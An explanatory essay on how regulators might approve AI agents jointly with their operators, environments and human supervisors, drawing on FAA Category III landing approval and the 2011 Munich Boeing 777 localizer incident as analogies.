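# Approving AI agents jointly with their deployment environment and human operators

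## What can an approval of an autonomous system cover?

An autonomous system, such as an aircraft that lands itself, a driverless taxi or an AI agent that handles a company's invoices, carries out a task without a person directing each step. Where such a system could injure people or lose their money, a public authority may require approval before anyone uses it, and must then decide what the approval covers. The authority can examine the machine or the software alone. It can also examine the place where the system will work, the organisation that will run it and the people who will oversee it, and grant a joint approval, which is valid only for that combination.

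Aviation authorities have long granted joint approvals. Permission for a Category III landing, made in very low visibility, depends on the aircraft, the runway, the crew and the airline. Road regulators limit a self-driving vehicle to an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which its driving system should work. In several countries, they license the company running the service separately. AI agents have no settled equivalent, partly because people use "the AI" to mean several things.

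### The parts of a deployment

The model is the trained AI system before anyone connects it to tools or puts it to a particular use. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text, and it cannot move money. The harness is the software, instructions, tools and permissions that turn the model into an agent, which carries out tasks by taking actions. Many engineers use "scaffold" to mean roughly the same thing. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from the AI software company Hugging Face, gives the formula agent = model + harness and notes that two products built on the same model can feel completely different because their harnesses differ. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model working together.

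Much of what a regulator would want to know about an agent depends on the harness. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Its action-space is the range of things it can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Its autonomy is the degree to which it decides how to act, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. A coding agent that may search and read any file, but change none, has a small action-space and a good deal of autonomy. If an agent using the same model could modify files and browse the web, but a person had to approve each step, it would have a large action-space and little autonomy.

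The environment consists of the computer systems, data, physical places and other people or agents that an autonomous system can affect or be affected by. For an agent that pays bills, this includes the bank's payment system, the supplier database and the inbox that receives invoices, including forged ones. Testers need to check the environment to know the outcome of an agent's work. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may report that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

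The operator is the organisation that runs the system, such as an airline, a robotaxi company or a bank. EU AI law calls it the deployer. It is often a different firm from the one that trained the model, and other firms may come between the two. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, calls this a problem of "many hands", in which different actors may select the data, train the model, adjust it, write the scaffolding and design the interface, making it hard to trace a harm to any one of them.

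Supervising staff are the pilots, remote assistants and reviewers who monitor, assist, correct or stop the system. Drone law distinguishes them from the operator. *Drone Operator Registration, Authorisations and Pilot Competency*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), explains that registration applies to the person or organisation responsible for the operation, while a pilot certificate applies to the individual who flies. If the registration lapses, flights may be illegal even though the pilot's certificate is still valid. Having supervising staff does not ensure that they can supervise. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), oversight of a single agent depends on whether the reviewer can understand the agent's decisions and keep up with their pace and volume.

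One agent used by one operator, in a stated environment and with stated supervising staff, is a deployment.

### Approving a design and approving its use

Type approval is a finding that a design meets a standard. Its advantage is that the design is examined once and everyone who uses it can rely on the result. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues type certificates for aircraft, engines and propellers, and its *Original Design Approval Process* requires a separate approval for a major change to a certified design.

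A type certificate, however, records that a design complies with the applicable requirements and does not itself authorise anyone to operate an aircraft, according to GlobalSpec's textbook *Airworthiness*. Each aircraft also needs its own document. US regulations (eCFR) define an airworthiness approval as a document certifying that the item conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

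Operational authorisation permits a particular operator to use an approved design in stated conditions. It can limit where an aircraft flies even when the aircraft is airworthy and its type is approved. US airlines receive theirs in a document called operations specifications. The governing rule, eCFR's *Contents of operations specifications*, requires a scheduled airline's document to list each aircraft by type, registration marking and serial number, each regular and alternate airport, the kinds of operation and any limits on routes. The airline may not use an aircraft or airport that is not listed.

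An operational authorisation can specify locations precisely or fairly loosely, depending on how the operator works. Under the same rule, charter and similar "supplemental" operators must still list every aircraft, but they need to list only special airport authorisations and limitations, while a scheduled airline needs a full list of airports. An on-demand operator's authorisation specifies a kind and area of operation.

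Authorities can also stack approvals, asking for more of them as the risk rises. The UK's version of the European drone regulation, *Categories of UAS operations* (UAS means unmanned aircraft system), does this in three steps:

- In the "open" category the operator needs no prior authorisation.
- In the "specific" category the operator needs an operational authorisation from the aviation authority or, in some cases, an authorisation by another route.
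- In the "certified" category the aircraft needs certification, the operator needs certification, and the remote pilot needs a licence where applicable.

EASA allows autonomous drones in the European specific and certified categories but bars them from the open category. Its reason is that they need a level of technical verification that the open category has no means of providing.

An approval is joint when it specifies a combination of parts and stops being valid if any of those parts changes. Separate approvals of the parts do not automatically add up to a joint one, since three authorities could certify the aircraft, the company and the pilot without anyone examining how they work together. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations adopting agents, makes a related distinction between three requirements for deployment: demonstrated technical support; permission under law, contract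 and internal policy; and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk. Meeting one of these requirements does not establish that the others are met.

### One model, three ways of paying suppliers

An invented case makes the difference concrete. A manufacturer receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month and considers three deployments of the same model.

| | Drafting | Capped | Unsupervised |
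|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do | Prepare payments, with no power to send them | Send payments up to $5,000 and refer larger ones to a reviewer | Send any payment |
| Supervising staff | A clerk checks and sends each payment | A reviewer is on call and can stop the agent | Nobody |
| If the agent enters the wrong bank account | The clerk may catch it before money leaves | Money leaves, up to $5,000 per payment | Money leaves, whatever the sum |

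These are ordinary points on existing scales. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes. One of its intermediate examples is an agent that needs approval only for payments above a preset amount. *AI-GRACE* distinguishes an agent that needs approval for each consequential external action from one with "bounded" autonomy, which acts alone within a mandate and escalates when it reaches the mandate's limits. *AI-GRACE*'s high-authority level still assumes supervision, so the unsupervised deployment goes further than that level allows.

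Suppose an authority has tested the model and certified that it gives the wrong bank account for one in a thousand realistic invoices. If the harness and the manufacturer's invoices resemble those in the test, that rate implies about two errors a month in each deployment, but it doesn't determine how much those errors cost.

In the drafting deployment, the number of wrong payments that get through depends on the clerk. A clerk who catches nine errors in ten lets through about one wrong payment every five months, while one who approves everything lets through two a month. The certificate contains nothing about the clerk, so the regulator cannot tell which kind of clerk the deployment has.

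In the capped deployment, two ordinary errors a month cost at most $10,000. Fraud could cost far more, because a forged invoice that gets past the model once may well do so again. Forty payments of $4,900 would total $196,000 without any of them exceeding the limit. A regulator would want to know whether the harness also caps the daily total, and whether the reviewer would notice a run of payments to a new account. *AI-GRACE* addresses this by requiring the deployment decision to cover the sequence of actions and the aggregate exposure as well as the single action.

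The certificate is most informative about the unsupervised deployment, because no person catches the model's errors before they cause losses. But the regulator cannot tell from the certificate that the deployment is unsupervised. The manufacturer could move from drafting to unsupervised payment by changing a few permissions and reassigning the clerk, and everything in the certificate would still be true.

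Companies already sort an agent's work in this way. IMDA reports on Dayos, a Singapore automation firm whose agent handles internal IT requests. The agent resolves about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos sorted the tickets by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step, none of which it could determine by testing the model alone.

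### Four units of approval

An authority could approve the model, a product for a stated purpose, an organisation or the whole deployment. There is a serious argument for each.

Approval of the model would work much like type approval. The developer would submit the model before release, and everyone who builds on it would rely on the result. Governments can also exert control at this level without a formal certificate. The US advocacy group ARI (2026) states that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of the most advanced models, on criteria the administration has not specified. The strongest reason to make the model the subject of approval is that it can be stolen or copied. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can bypass the safeguards that others added downstream and redeploy it unsafely.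 Conditions on a bank's reviewers would not restrain someone who stole the model and ran it elsewhere.

Approval of a product for a stated purpose is narrower. The developer or vendor would say what the agent is for, and the authority would test it for that. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* records that the EU's AI Act began in 2021 as a proposal organised around a system's intended purpose. The case for this approach is that competence at one task, or permission to do it, is weak evidence of competence or permission for another. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that certification should be task-specific, so that permission to compare product listings does not automatically authorise payments. In the manufacturer's case, drafting and sending would need separate approvals. However, approval for "sends supplier payments" might cover both the capped and unsupervised deployments unless the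 stated purpose also mentioned supervision.

Approval of the organisation focuses on how a company manages its systems over time. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating at this level, though it discusses large AI developers rather than operators. One trigger it suggests is annual spending of more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development. Its best argument is that a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous, whereas a medicine already shipped rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does later. An operator that can change an agent's permissions within hours seems more like the bank, because its later decisions can make an approved agent riskier.

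A single approval of the whole deployment would cover the agent, its operator, its environment and its supervising staff. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a move in this direction, from describing models to authorising specific deployments. The strongest reason for this approach is that the risk depends on the combination of these parts, which can change while each part remains certified. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that this can happen partway through a task, when a security control fails or the environment moves outside the conditions in which the agent was evaluated. An authority using this approach could reach a different decision on each of the manufacturer's three deployments, and would have to reassess if the firm raised the $5,000 limit or took the reviewer off call.

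## How is a Category III landing approved?

In a Category III landing, visibility is so poor that the pilots may see little or nothing of the runway before touchdown. An autopilot usually lands the aircraft while the pilots monitor it. A US airline may make these landings only if its operations specifications allow them. The FAA grants this permission only after examining the landing system, the crews, the runways, the maintenance programme and the airline's record.

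The main guidance is the FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (Advisory Circular 120-118, 2018). It describes one acceptable way to get permission, and an airline may propose another.

### Visibility, height and failure

Authorities classify instrument approaches by decision height and runway visual range (RVR). Decision height is the height at which the pilots must abandon the landing unless they can see enough to continue. RVR is the distance along the runway over which a pilot can see its markings or lights. Instruments beside the runway measure RVR, often at three places: where aircraft touch down, at the midpoint, and where they finish slowing down (the "rollout" end). US rules give RVR in feet.

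| Category | Lowest standard decision height | Lowest standard RVR |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet | 1,800 feet |
| II | 100 feet | 1,000 feet |
| III | Below 100 feet, or none | Below 1,000 feet; 300 feet is the lowest the FAA authorises |

An airliner landing at 140 knots covers 300 feet in about 1.3 seconds, which is too little time for its pilots to find the runway by eye and correct the aircraft's path, so they depend on guidance from the ground. In an instrument landing system (ILS), a radio beam called the localizer marks the runway's centreline, and another called the glideslope marks a descent path of about three degrees. Close to the ground, a radio altimeter measures the aircraft's height, and the automatic system raises the nose to soften the touchdown, which is called the flare. Some aircraft also have a rollout system, which keeps them on the centreline until they slow to taxi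 speed.

The minimum permitted visibility depends largely on what happens when part of this equipment fails. A fail-passive system may stop working, but its failure doesn't significantly change the aircraft's path or attitude. The pilots then normally go around, abandoning the landing and climbing away. Landing with a fail-passive system always requires a decision height, typically no lower than 50 feet. By that height, the pilots must see enough to verify that the aircraft will touch down in the right part of the runway.

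A fail-operational system can still complete the landing after any single component fails. One arrangement uses three autopilots, so that if one fails the other two can still check each other. Pilots flying with a fail-operational landing and rollout system generally use an alert height instead of a decision height, where they decide whether to land based on what they can see. The airline sets the alert height at 200 feet or lower, with the FAA's approval. If a redundant part fails above the alert height, the pilots go around. If it fails below that height, the aircraft can continue to a safe landing.

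The lowest RVR the FAA will authorise follows from these distinctions:

| Landing system | Rollout system | Touchdown RVR | Midpoint RVR | Rollout-end RVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-passive or fail-operational | None | 600 | 600 | 300 |
| Fail-passive | Either kind | 600 | 400 | 300 |
| Fail-operational | Fail-passive | 400 | 400 | 300 |
| Fail-operational | Fail-operational | 300 | 300 | 300 |

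Each figure in the table corresponds to something a pilot has to do. An RVR of 600 feet is the least that lets a pilot at a height of 50 feet verify where the aircraft will touch down, or steer it at high speed along the runway without guidance. With an RVR of 400 feet, a pilot can confirm that the rollout system is working and take over if it fails. With fail-operational landing and rollout systems, the pilots can land without seeing the runway. The lowest figure is still 300 feet because they then have to turn off the runway and taxi by eye, and the FAA accepts 300 feet as the lowest visibility generally usable for that.

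### What the FAA examines

The aircraft's approved flight manual normally records that the airborne system's design has passed the airworthiness tests for Category III. No single failure may remove all Category III capability, and no combination of failures may prevent a safe go-around, unless the FAA accepts that the failure is extremely improbable. The pilots must also be able to intervene if they see the system performing badly.

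The FAA's companion guidance for manufacturers, *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems*, generally advises against showing "CAT III" on cockpit displays in new designs to indicate that the landing system is ready. It recommends a label such as "LAND 3" instead, because the crew, the airline or the runway may not be eligible for Category III even when the equipment is.

Pilots study the ground equipment, the airborne system and how it can fail, and the visual cues they can expect at each stage. Their simulator training then includes landings at the lowest permitted visibility, equipment failures, and go-arounds so low that the wheels may touch the runway. If an airline uses more than one kind of landing equipment, its training must cover each combination of equipment and category. Dispatchers, who share control of the flight from the ground, also need training.

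To qualify for automatic Category III landings, a pilot must demonstrate at least one automatic landing to a complete stop and one go-around started at or below the decision or alert height. A pilot who flies the landing by hand, following guidance on a head-up display, must also demonstrate a response to a failure. For these hand-flown landings, the FAA recommends that a captain trained only in a simulator first make at least ten ordinary landings with the equipment. In refresher training, airlines may spend less time on manoeuvres that pilots perform well every day and more on failures they rarely encounter.

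A US runway normally qualifies for Category III landings through a published Category III procedure. The ILS beam must be good enough to guide an aircraft at least 3,000 feet past the start of the runway, because a rollout system may keep using it after touchdown. The runway needs approach lights, touchdown-zone lights, centreline lights and high-intensity edge lights. It also needs three working RVR sensors, although one may be temporarily out of service for a fail-operational landing.

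The airport must also keep vehicles and other aircraft out of the ILS critical area, the ground near the antennas where they could distort the beam. At Munich in 2011, a departing aircraft disturbed the localizer signal, and a Boeing 777 making an automatic landing left the runway. Runway approval therefore covers how controllers manage traffic as well as the installed equipment.

**Maintenance.** The airline needs an approved maintenance programme for its low-visibility equipment. To keep its Category III status, each aircraft should have made at least one satisfactory approach with the system, or passed a ground check, in the previous 30 days. For Category II the interval is six months. Good results from other aircraft in the fleet do not normally count, because each aircraft has its own sensors, wiring and repair history. The airline can earn longer intervals by showing that its equipment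 is reliable.

The programme must also track temporary changes of status. If a mechanic who lacks the relevant qualification works on an aircraft's landing system, the airline may have to downgrade the aircraft. If a fault keeps coming back, the aircraft stays downgraded until someone verifies the repair. Pilots, mechanics and dispatchers all need to know its current status, because an aircraft that is fit to fly may not be fit for a Category III landing.

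The FAA combines these requirements in a paragraph of the airline's operations specifications called C060. The sample C060 in the FAA's 2018 guidance lists the lowest runway visual range allowed for each make, model and series of aircraft, and the landing and rollout systems each limit depends on. It allows those limits only for captains and first officers who have completed the airline's approved training and qualified with one of its check pilots or an FAA inspector. It also lists each approved foreign runway and requires the airline to maintain the aircraft under its low-visibility programme.

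The paragraph also sets conditions for each flight. The pilots may not begin the final approach unless the latest RVR reports meet the limit and the required ground equipment works. The crosswind limit is 15 knots, or the limit in the flight manual if that is lower. If the localizer or glideslope fails before touchdown, the pilots must go around.

C060 is therefore a joint approval. A flight does not have Category III permission if either the captain is unqualified or the aircraft missed its 30-day check.

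### The highest of three limits

The FAA describes Category III limits as a "three-legged stool". The legs are the capabilities of the aircraft's landing system, the qualification of the crew, and the classification of the approach system at the runway. Each has its own lowest RVR, and the highest of the three applies:

lowest permitted RVR = max(aircraft limit, crew limit, runway limit)

In the FAA's example, a crew authorised to land at RVR 300 still has a minimum of 600 if either the aircraft or the approach is limited to 600. If the aircraft is limited to 600 and the runway to 300, the minimum is max(600, 300, 300) = 600. If the aircraft can manage 300 but the approach is limited to 600, the minimum is max(300, 300, 600) = 600.

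Under this rule, strength in one part cannot offset weakness in another. Averaging the three limits would give 400 in both examples and would permit landings that one of the parts could not support. Taking the maximum also shows the airline which part it would have to improve, since a better autopilot will not help if the runway is the limit.

In practice, the airline has its own limit in addition to those of the aircraft, crew and runway. Pilots combine the figure published for the runway with their airline's operations specifications. An airline still proving its Category III programme may be held to RVR 600 even when the other three could all support 300.

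The limits can also change during a flight. Under the sample C060, an aircraft whose rollout system fails needs an RVR of at least 600 at touchdown and at the midpoint. If the landing system still works fully but the rollout system has dropped from fail-operational to fail-passive, the minimum is 400. The FAA sets these fallback limits in advance, so the crew don't have to judge how much capability a failure has removed.

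The formula treats the limits as independent, but an aircraft and a runway that are each acceptable sometimes do not work well together. The main example is uneven ground before the runway. A radio altimeter measures height above whatever lies directly below the aircraft, so a valley or sea wall can alter its readings just before the landing system begins to flare. Two types of aircraft may respond differently to the same ground.

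At runways with this problem, the FAA evaluates the aircraft and runway together. The first time an airline seeks approval for a type of aircraft to land automatically at any such runway, an evaluator watches at least four to six landings without paying passengers. The airline must use a typical, ordinarily maintained aircraft from its fleet, not one selected or adjusted for the test. Instruments normally record the aircraft's height, pitch, speed and throttle position throughout the landing. The airline then confirms the result over its first operational landings, typically 15 or more.

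Only some of this evidence carries over to another runway or airline. A Boeing 767 approved for the uneven approach at Seattle still needs a new evaluation at Pittsburgh, although the FAA generally does not require recorded data the second time. If one airline already has approval for an aircraft type at a runway, a second airline flying the same type there can usually rely on that evaluation and report 15 or more successful landings of its own, in weather good enough to land without the system.

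The FAA applies similar reasoning to hybrid landing systems, which combine an autopilot with a head-up display. Each element must be suitable for Category III by itself, and the combination must perform as safely as a single system approved for the same visibility.

### The airline's own demonstration

An airline has to show that it can run a Category III programme with its own crews, mechanics and procedures. It first makes a set number of landings with the equipment, in weather that does not require Category III. In the validation phases that follow, it works at progressively lower limits while the FAA checks that its maintenance and operating procedures are suitable. The requirements depend on its experience:

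| Airline seeking Category III | Landings | First validation phase | Second validation phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category I experience only | 100, at Category I limits | RVR 1,200 for six months | RVR 700 or 600 for six months |
| Category II experience, using its existing aircraft and equipment | 25, at its current Category II limits | Three months, which may overlap with the landings | RVR 700 or 600 for three months |

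After the second phase, the FAA may authorise RVR 400, or 300 if the aircraft has a fail-operational rollout system. The 700 figure in the table applies to some aircraft approved under older criteria.

The experienced airline's path is shorter partly because it has already done some of the work. To count as experienced in Category II, it must have held an unrestricted authorisation for at least a year. If an airline has only Category I experience, the FAA treats its aircraft type as new for this purpose, however long the type has been in the fleet, because the airline has not yet maintained and flown it to low-visibility standards.

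At least 90% of the required landings must succeed, and a qualified FAA inspector should observe at least 10% of the required landings. The airline records each approach that it could not start or had to abandon, and each time a pilot had to intervene to make the touchdown safe. It also investigates the causes. An approach may fail because the autopilot disconnected, or because a controller turned the aircraft towards the runway too late or let another aircraft disturb the guidance beam. If there are too many failures, the FAA can call for more landings or for changes to procedures or equipment.

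For at least the first year after authorisation, the airline sends the FAA a monthly summary of satisfactory and unsatisfactory approaches, with the unsatisfactory ones listed by airport and individual aircraft so that a pattern at one runway or in one aircraft should show up. If a system failure forces the crew to intervene below 100 feet in weather worse than Category I, the airline should report it as soon as possible.

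A small fleet might take years to make 100 suitable landings, so the FAA can require fewer. In the past, it has let airlines do up to half of the landings in an advanced simulator.

How much can 100 landings show? Suppose that each landing has the same chance of failing and that the results are independent. A one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a result as good as the one observed, or better, would occur only 5% of the time. With no failures in 100 landings, the bound p satisfies (1 − p)^100 = 0.05, which gives about 3%. The same method gives these results:

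| Result | Observed failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 100 | 0% | 3% |
| 10 failures in 100 | 10% | 16% |
| No failures in 25 | 0% | 11% |
| 2 failures in 25 | 8% | 23% |

The second and fourth rows are the worst results that meet the 90% standard. An airline with a true failure rate of 15% would pass the 100-landing test about one time in ten and the 25-landing test about one time in four. The 25-landing test is weak evidence by itself and makes sense only alongside the airline's year or more of Category II operations.

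Most of the failures counted in these percentages are not accidents. For example, the autopilot may disconnect, and the pilot then lands by hand in good visibility or goes around. A sample of 100 landings is large enough to reveal poorly maintained equipment or confused procedures at an airline, because those problems tend to cause frequent failures, but it is too small to reveal a fault that puts one landing in a million off the runway.

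The monthly reports narrow the range of plausible failure rates, but not enough to show that a failure occurs less than once in ten million landings. An airline that made 1,000 approaches in its first year without a failure would lower the upper bound on its failure rate to about 0.3%. To show a rate below one in ten million with the same confidence, it would need about 30 million landings without a failure, which would take 82 years at 1,000 landings a day.

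### Why the design is tested only once

Evidence about very rare accidents has to come from the design's airworthiness case, the tests and analysis that support its type approval. For a landing system working normally across the expected range of conditions, the FAA's airworthiness criteria include these limits:

- The chance of touching down more than 2,700 feet past the start of the runway must not exceed one in a million.
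- The chance of touching down with the outer wheels more than 70 feet from the centreline must not exceed one in a million. On the 150-foot-wide runway assumed in the criteria, that would put them within five feet of the edge.
- The chance of descending fast enough at touchdown to reach the aircraft's structural limit load must not exceed one in a million.
- The chance of banking so far that a wing or engine hits the ground must not exceed one in ten million.

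Equipment failures have separate limits. A malfunction that would prevent both a safe landing and a safe go-around must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA defines as a probability of around one in a billion or less per flight hour or per event. If the system detects the malfunction and warns the pilots in time for them to intervene, the FAA accepts a higher probability, up to one in ten million. The airworthiness case then relies on the pilots to act on the warning, and the training and checks described above justify that reliance.

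Flight tests alone could not establish such numbers. The manufacturer is expected to make roughly 100 test approaches, of which at least 95% should succeed below 500 feet, but that sample has the same statistical limits as the airline's. So the manufacturer relies heavily on analysis and simulation. It must vary the aircraft's weight, balance, speed and flap settings, along with wind, turbulence, runway slope and airport elevation, according to how often each is likely to occur. It must also examine difficult terrain, including a runway on a hilltop and one behind a 20-foot sea wall.

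A result of one in a million depends on these assumptions. If an airline used narrower runways, landed in stronger crosswinds or let its sensors drift out of calibration, the calculation would no longer apply to its landings. The operational authorisation keeps the airline within the conditions for which the airworthiness case was made. No airline could collect the evidence about rare accidents itself, so the type approval provides it.

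This division explains why airlines do not each have to prove the design again. The FAA's stated reason is to minimise repeated demonstrations and make the best use of analysis and flight testing. If 50 airlines each made 100 faultless landings with the same design, their combined record would bring the upper bound on its failure rate down only to about 0.06%. The landings would be expensive, and that bound is far too high to show that failures are as rare as one in a million. Maintenance and training, however, differ between airlines, so one airline's good record is poor evidence about another's.

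If an aircraft lacks the necessary airworthiness demonstration, perhaps because its manufacturer never sought Category III approval, an airline can propose its own programme. The airline must then collect as much evidence about performance and reliability as the manufacturer would have had to provide.

Rule changes also affect the two kinds of approval differently. A design mostly has to meet the airworthiness rules that were in force when the FAA set the basis for certifying it, while an airline must always meet the current operating rules. An older landing system can therefore keep the approval it received under earlier criteria. If the airline using it wants a benefit that only the newer criteria offer, the equipment has to meet those criteria as well.

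### Europe, the UK and the earlier circulars

The European system has the same basic structure. Under the EU's air operations regulation, an airline needs both a suitably certified aircraft and a specific approval for low-visibility operations. The UK kept this arrangement in its own law after leaving the EU. The FAA recognises much of the work done under both systems. It accepts airworthiness demonstrations that use agreed European criteria and, for foreign airlines' aircraft, can accept flight manuals that reflect approval by EASA or the UK Civil Aviation Authority.

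One remaining difference is that the European criteria include an alert for when the aircraft strays too far from the beam, which the FAA approves but does not require. The FAA stopped using the subcategories IIIa, IIIb and IIIc in 2011, but some foreign documents still used them in 2018. Under the international definitions that the FAA reproduced that year, IIIa went down to an RVR of 175 metres and IIIb to 50 metres, while IIIc had no visibility limit. The FAA's lowest authorised RVR, 300 feet or about 75 metres, is stricter than IIIb or IIIc.

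A foreign airline may qualify to make Category III landings in the United States without a separate US demonstration if it has more than six months' experience of Category II or III operations in the same type of aircraft and its home authority does not require such a demonstration. It must follow its home authority's limits or the standard US ones, whichever are more restrictive. It may still need extra tests at runways with uneven ground.

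The FAA's guidance on Category III expanded as the technology improved. An early version, Advisory Circular 120-28B, covered only IIIa landings by aircraft with fail-passive or fail-operational automatic systems. A separate FAA document for runways, *Procedures for the Approval of Facilities*, listed US runways that met the international requirements and others that qualified under alternative domestic criteria. The next version of the guidance, *Criteria for Approval of Category III Landing Weather Minima*, added IIIb landings. It covered both the airline's permission and the installation of the airborne equipment. The FAA granted the permission by amending the airline's operations specifications, as it does now.

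By December 1997 an advisory committee to the FAA was considering a draft revision harmonised with European practice. The final version, the FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category III Weather Minima* (1999), added head-up displays, satellite navigation and low-visibility take-offs, but still covered both operational and equipment approval in one circular. The FAA separated them in 2018, when Advisory Circular 120-118 took over the rules for airlines. The equipment criteria for manufacturers stayed in the older circulars until separate airworthiness guidance replaced them.

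## What happens when an automatic landing is made outside its approved conditions?

Airlines also use their Category III landing systems in better weather, when many of the approval's conditions don't apply. On 3 November 2011 a Boeing 777 arriving at Munich from Manchester made an automatic landing in weather good enough for an ordinary Category I approach. The autopilot followed a distorted radio beam off the left side of the runway. The aircraft swung back across the runway and stopped in the grass on the right. Nobody was injured. The Aviation Safety Network, an online accident database, lists the flight as Singapore Airlines SQ327.

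The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, found no fault in the aircraft, the runway's ILS or the pilots' qualifications. The aircraft was certified for Category III landings, was in good repair and had last landed automatically eight days earlier. The ILS was cleared for Category III. Both pilots held the required licences, and the captain was an instructor with 12,416 flying hours.

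### The landing at Munich

Fog covered the airport that morning, and until about 11:00 controllers left the wide gaps between aircraft that Category II and III landings require. By the time the 777 arrived, just after noon, visibility had risen to 2,000 metres and the cloud base to about 300 feet, with some patches at 200, and controllers had gone back to Category I spacing.

The captain chose an automatic landing. The airline's operations manual recommended one when visibility was 2 kilometres or less, or the cloud base was 500 feet or lower. Under German rules, pilots who wanted Category II or III protection in better weather had to ask for it. The crew knew the protection was not in place, according to the BFU, but did not tell air traffic control that they planned to land automatically.

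The controller was clearing a queue of departures that had built up during the fog. He let a smaller airliner, a BAE 146-RJ85, take off ahead of the 777 with about one runway length between them, which was acceptable for Category I.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 12:08:13 | The RJ85 begins its take-off run, with the 777 about 2.1 nautical miles from the runway |
| 12:09:02 | At about 110 feet, the 777 starts to receive an irregular localizer signal |
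| 12:09:10 | At about 30 feet, the signal begins to drift steadily |
| 12:09:16 | The 777's left main wheels touch down |
| 12:09:18 | The captain begins to apply right rudder |
| 12:09:23 | The 777 leaves the runway |
| 12:09:26 | The autopilot disengages |
| 12:09:29 | The RJ85 passes over the localizer antenna |
| 12:09:51 | The 777 stops |

### How a departing aircraft bends the beam

The localizer antenna stands beyond the far end of the runway and transmits towards arriving aircraft. Its signal carries two tones, one stronger to the left of the centreline and the other stronger to the right. A receiver on the arriving aircraft calculates the aircraft's position from the difference between the tones. Metal surfaces reflect and block radio waves, so another aircraft passing in front of the antenna can change that difference. The autopilot then steers towards a misplaced centreline.

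Airports protect the signal by keeping aircraft and vehicles out of two areas. Aircraft or vehicles in the critical area, close to the antennas, would probably distort the signal too much for any aircraft using it. In the larger sensitive area around it, they may distort the signal too much for an automatic landing. Controllers also have to space departures from arrivals, because an aircraft taking off flies over the localizer antenna. Under international guidance, it should pass the antenna before the arriving aircraft descends to 200 feet. The RJ85 passed it about half a minute too late.

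However, the standard did not apply in the weather at Munich. The same guidance calls for protecting the critical area when the cloud base is below 800 feet or the visibility is below 3,000 metres. It calls for protecting the sensitive area and spacing out departures only when the cloud base is below 200 feet or the runway visual range is below 600 metres. Conditions at Munich fell between these limits. The protected areas on the ground were clear because the airport was still on standby for Category II and III operations, but the wider spacing had ended.

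Full protection slows traffic, so airports have a good reason to drop it when the weather improves. A pilot landing by hand can then see the runway from 200 or 300 feet and no longer needs the beam, but an autopilot depends on it all the way down.

### The failed go-around

At Munich, all three of the 777's localizer receivers picked up the same distorted signal and indicated the same wrong centreline. The redundancy of the fail-operational system did not help because it guards against a failed component, and no component had failed. The autopilot kept following the beam, although it had a monitor designed to detect interference and make it ignore the beam. The ILS monitors on the ground recorded no fault because the disturbance was too brief.

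The pilots realised that something was wrong only at about 30 feet. The captain told investigators that he pressed the go-around buttons, and sounds on the cockpit recording support this without proving it. He seems to have pressed them just as the left wheels touched down. Boeing's design deactivates the automatic go-around once the aircraft is on the ground, so the buttons had no effect.

Meanwhile, the autopilot had switched to its rollout mode and was steering left along the distorted beam. The captain's rudder inputs had no effect while the autopilot was engaged. It disengaged only after both pilots had pushed hard on the pedals, and by then the aircraft was on the grass. The pilots could still have gone around by hand after touchdown, but they judged that more dangerous than staying on the ground.

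The BFU listed four immediate causes:

- The crew decided to land automatically without the necessary conditions on the ground.
- The departing RJ85 disturbed the localizer signal.
- The pilots could not keep the aircraft on the runway because the autopilot was still engaged.
- The crew had not noticed that touchdown had deactivated the go-around mode, and the aircraft's behaviour confused them.

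The investigators also found one systemic cause. The airline's manual recommended automatic landings in Category I weather, which allowed crews to choose one without considering the conditions on the ground. They called this crew's choice understandable.

The report's section on safety recommendations lists only measures that the airline had already taken. It had given crews more guidance on going around after touchdown, and added simulator training for that manoeuvre and for localizer deviations below 50 feet. These measures help crews respond to a distorted beam, but they don't prevent the distortion. To prevent it, the BFU says in its analysis that it should become a global standard for crews to tell air traffic control in good time when they plan an automatic landing and low-visibility procedures are not in force.

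### A condition that nobody checked

The incident at Munich would probably not have happened if the crew had radioed the controller that they were making an automatic landing. The air traffic service told the BFU that the controller would have held the RJ85 in that case. Returning to Category III spacing would have taken little effort, because the departing aircraft were still waiting at the Category II and III holding points.

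The Munich incident is good evidence that approving an aircraft, a runway and a crew separately can leave a gap, but weaker evidence that a joint approval would have closed it. The airline's manuals already warned that other aircraft could bend the beam, and told pilots to guard the controls and be ready to disconnect the autopilot. The German rules already explained how to request protection. But written conditions only protect people if someone checks them at the time. For a Category III landing, the crew have to check the latest visibility reports before they begin the final approach, but nothing made the Munich crew or the controller check whether the beam was protected.

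The 777 was also not breaking the terms of a Category III approval, because in that weather it was not making a Category III landing. In the US, the FAA's 2018 circular for airlines similarly allows automatic landings without a special demonstration on runways with lesser facilities, and leaves the precautions to the airline and its crews.

Such landings are common, partly because airlines use them to earn and keep Category III permission. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) notes that airlines often make automatic approaches and landings for maintenance, training or reliability programmes, sometimes in weather that does not require the beam to be protected.

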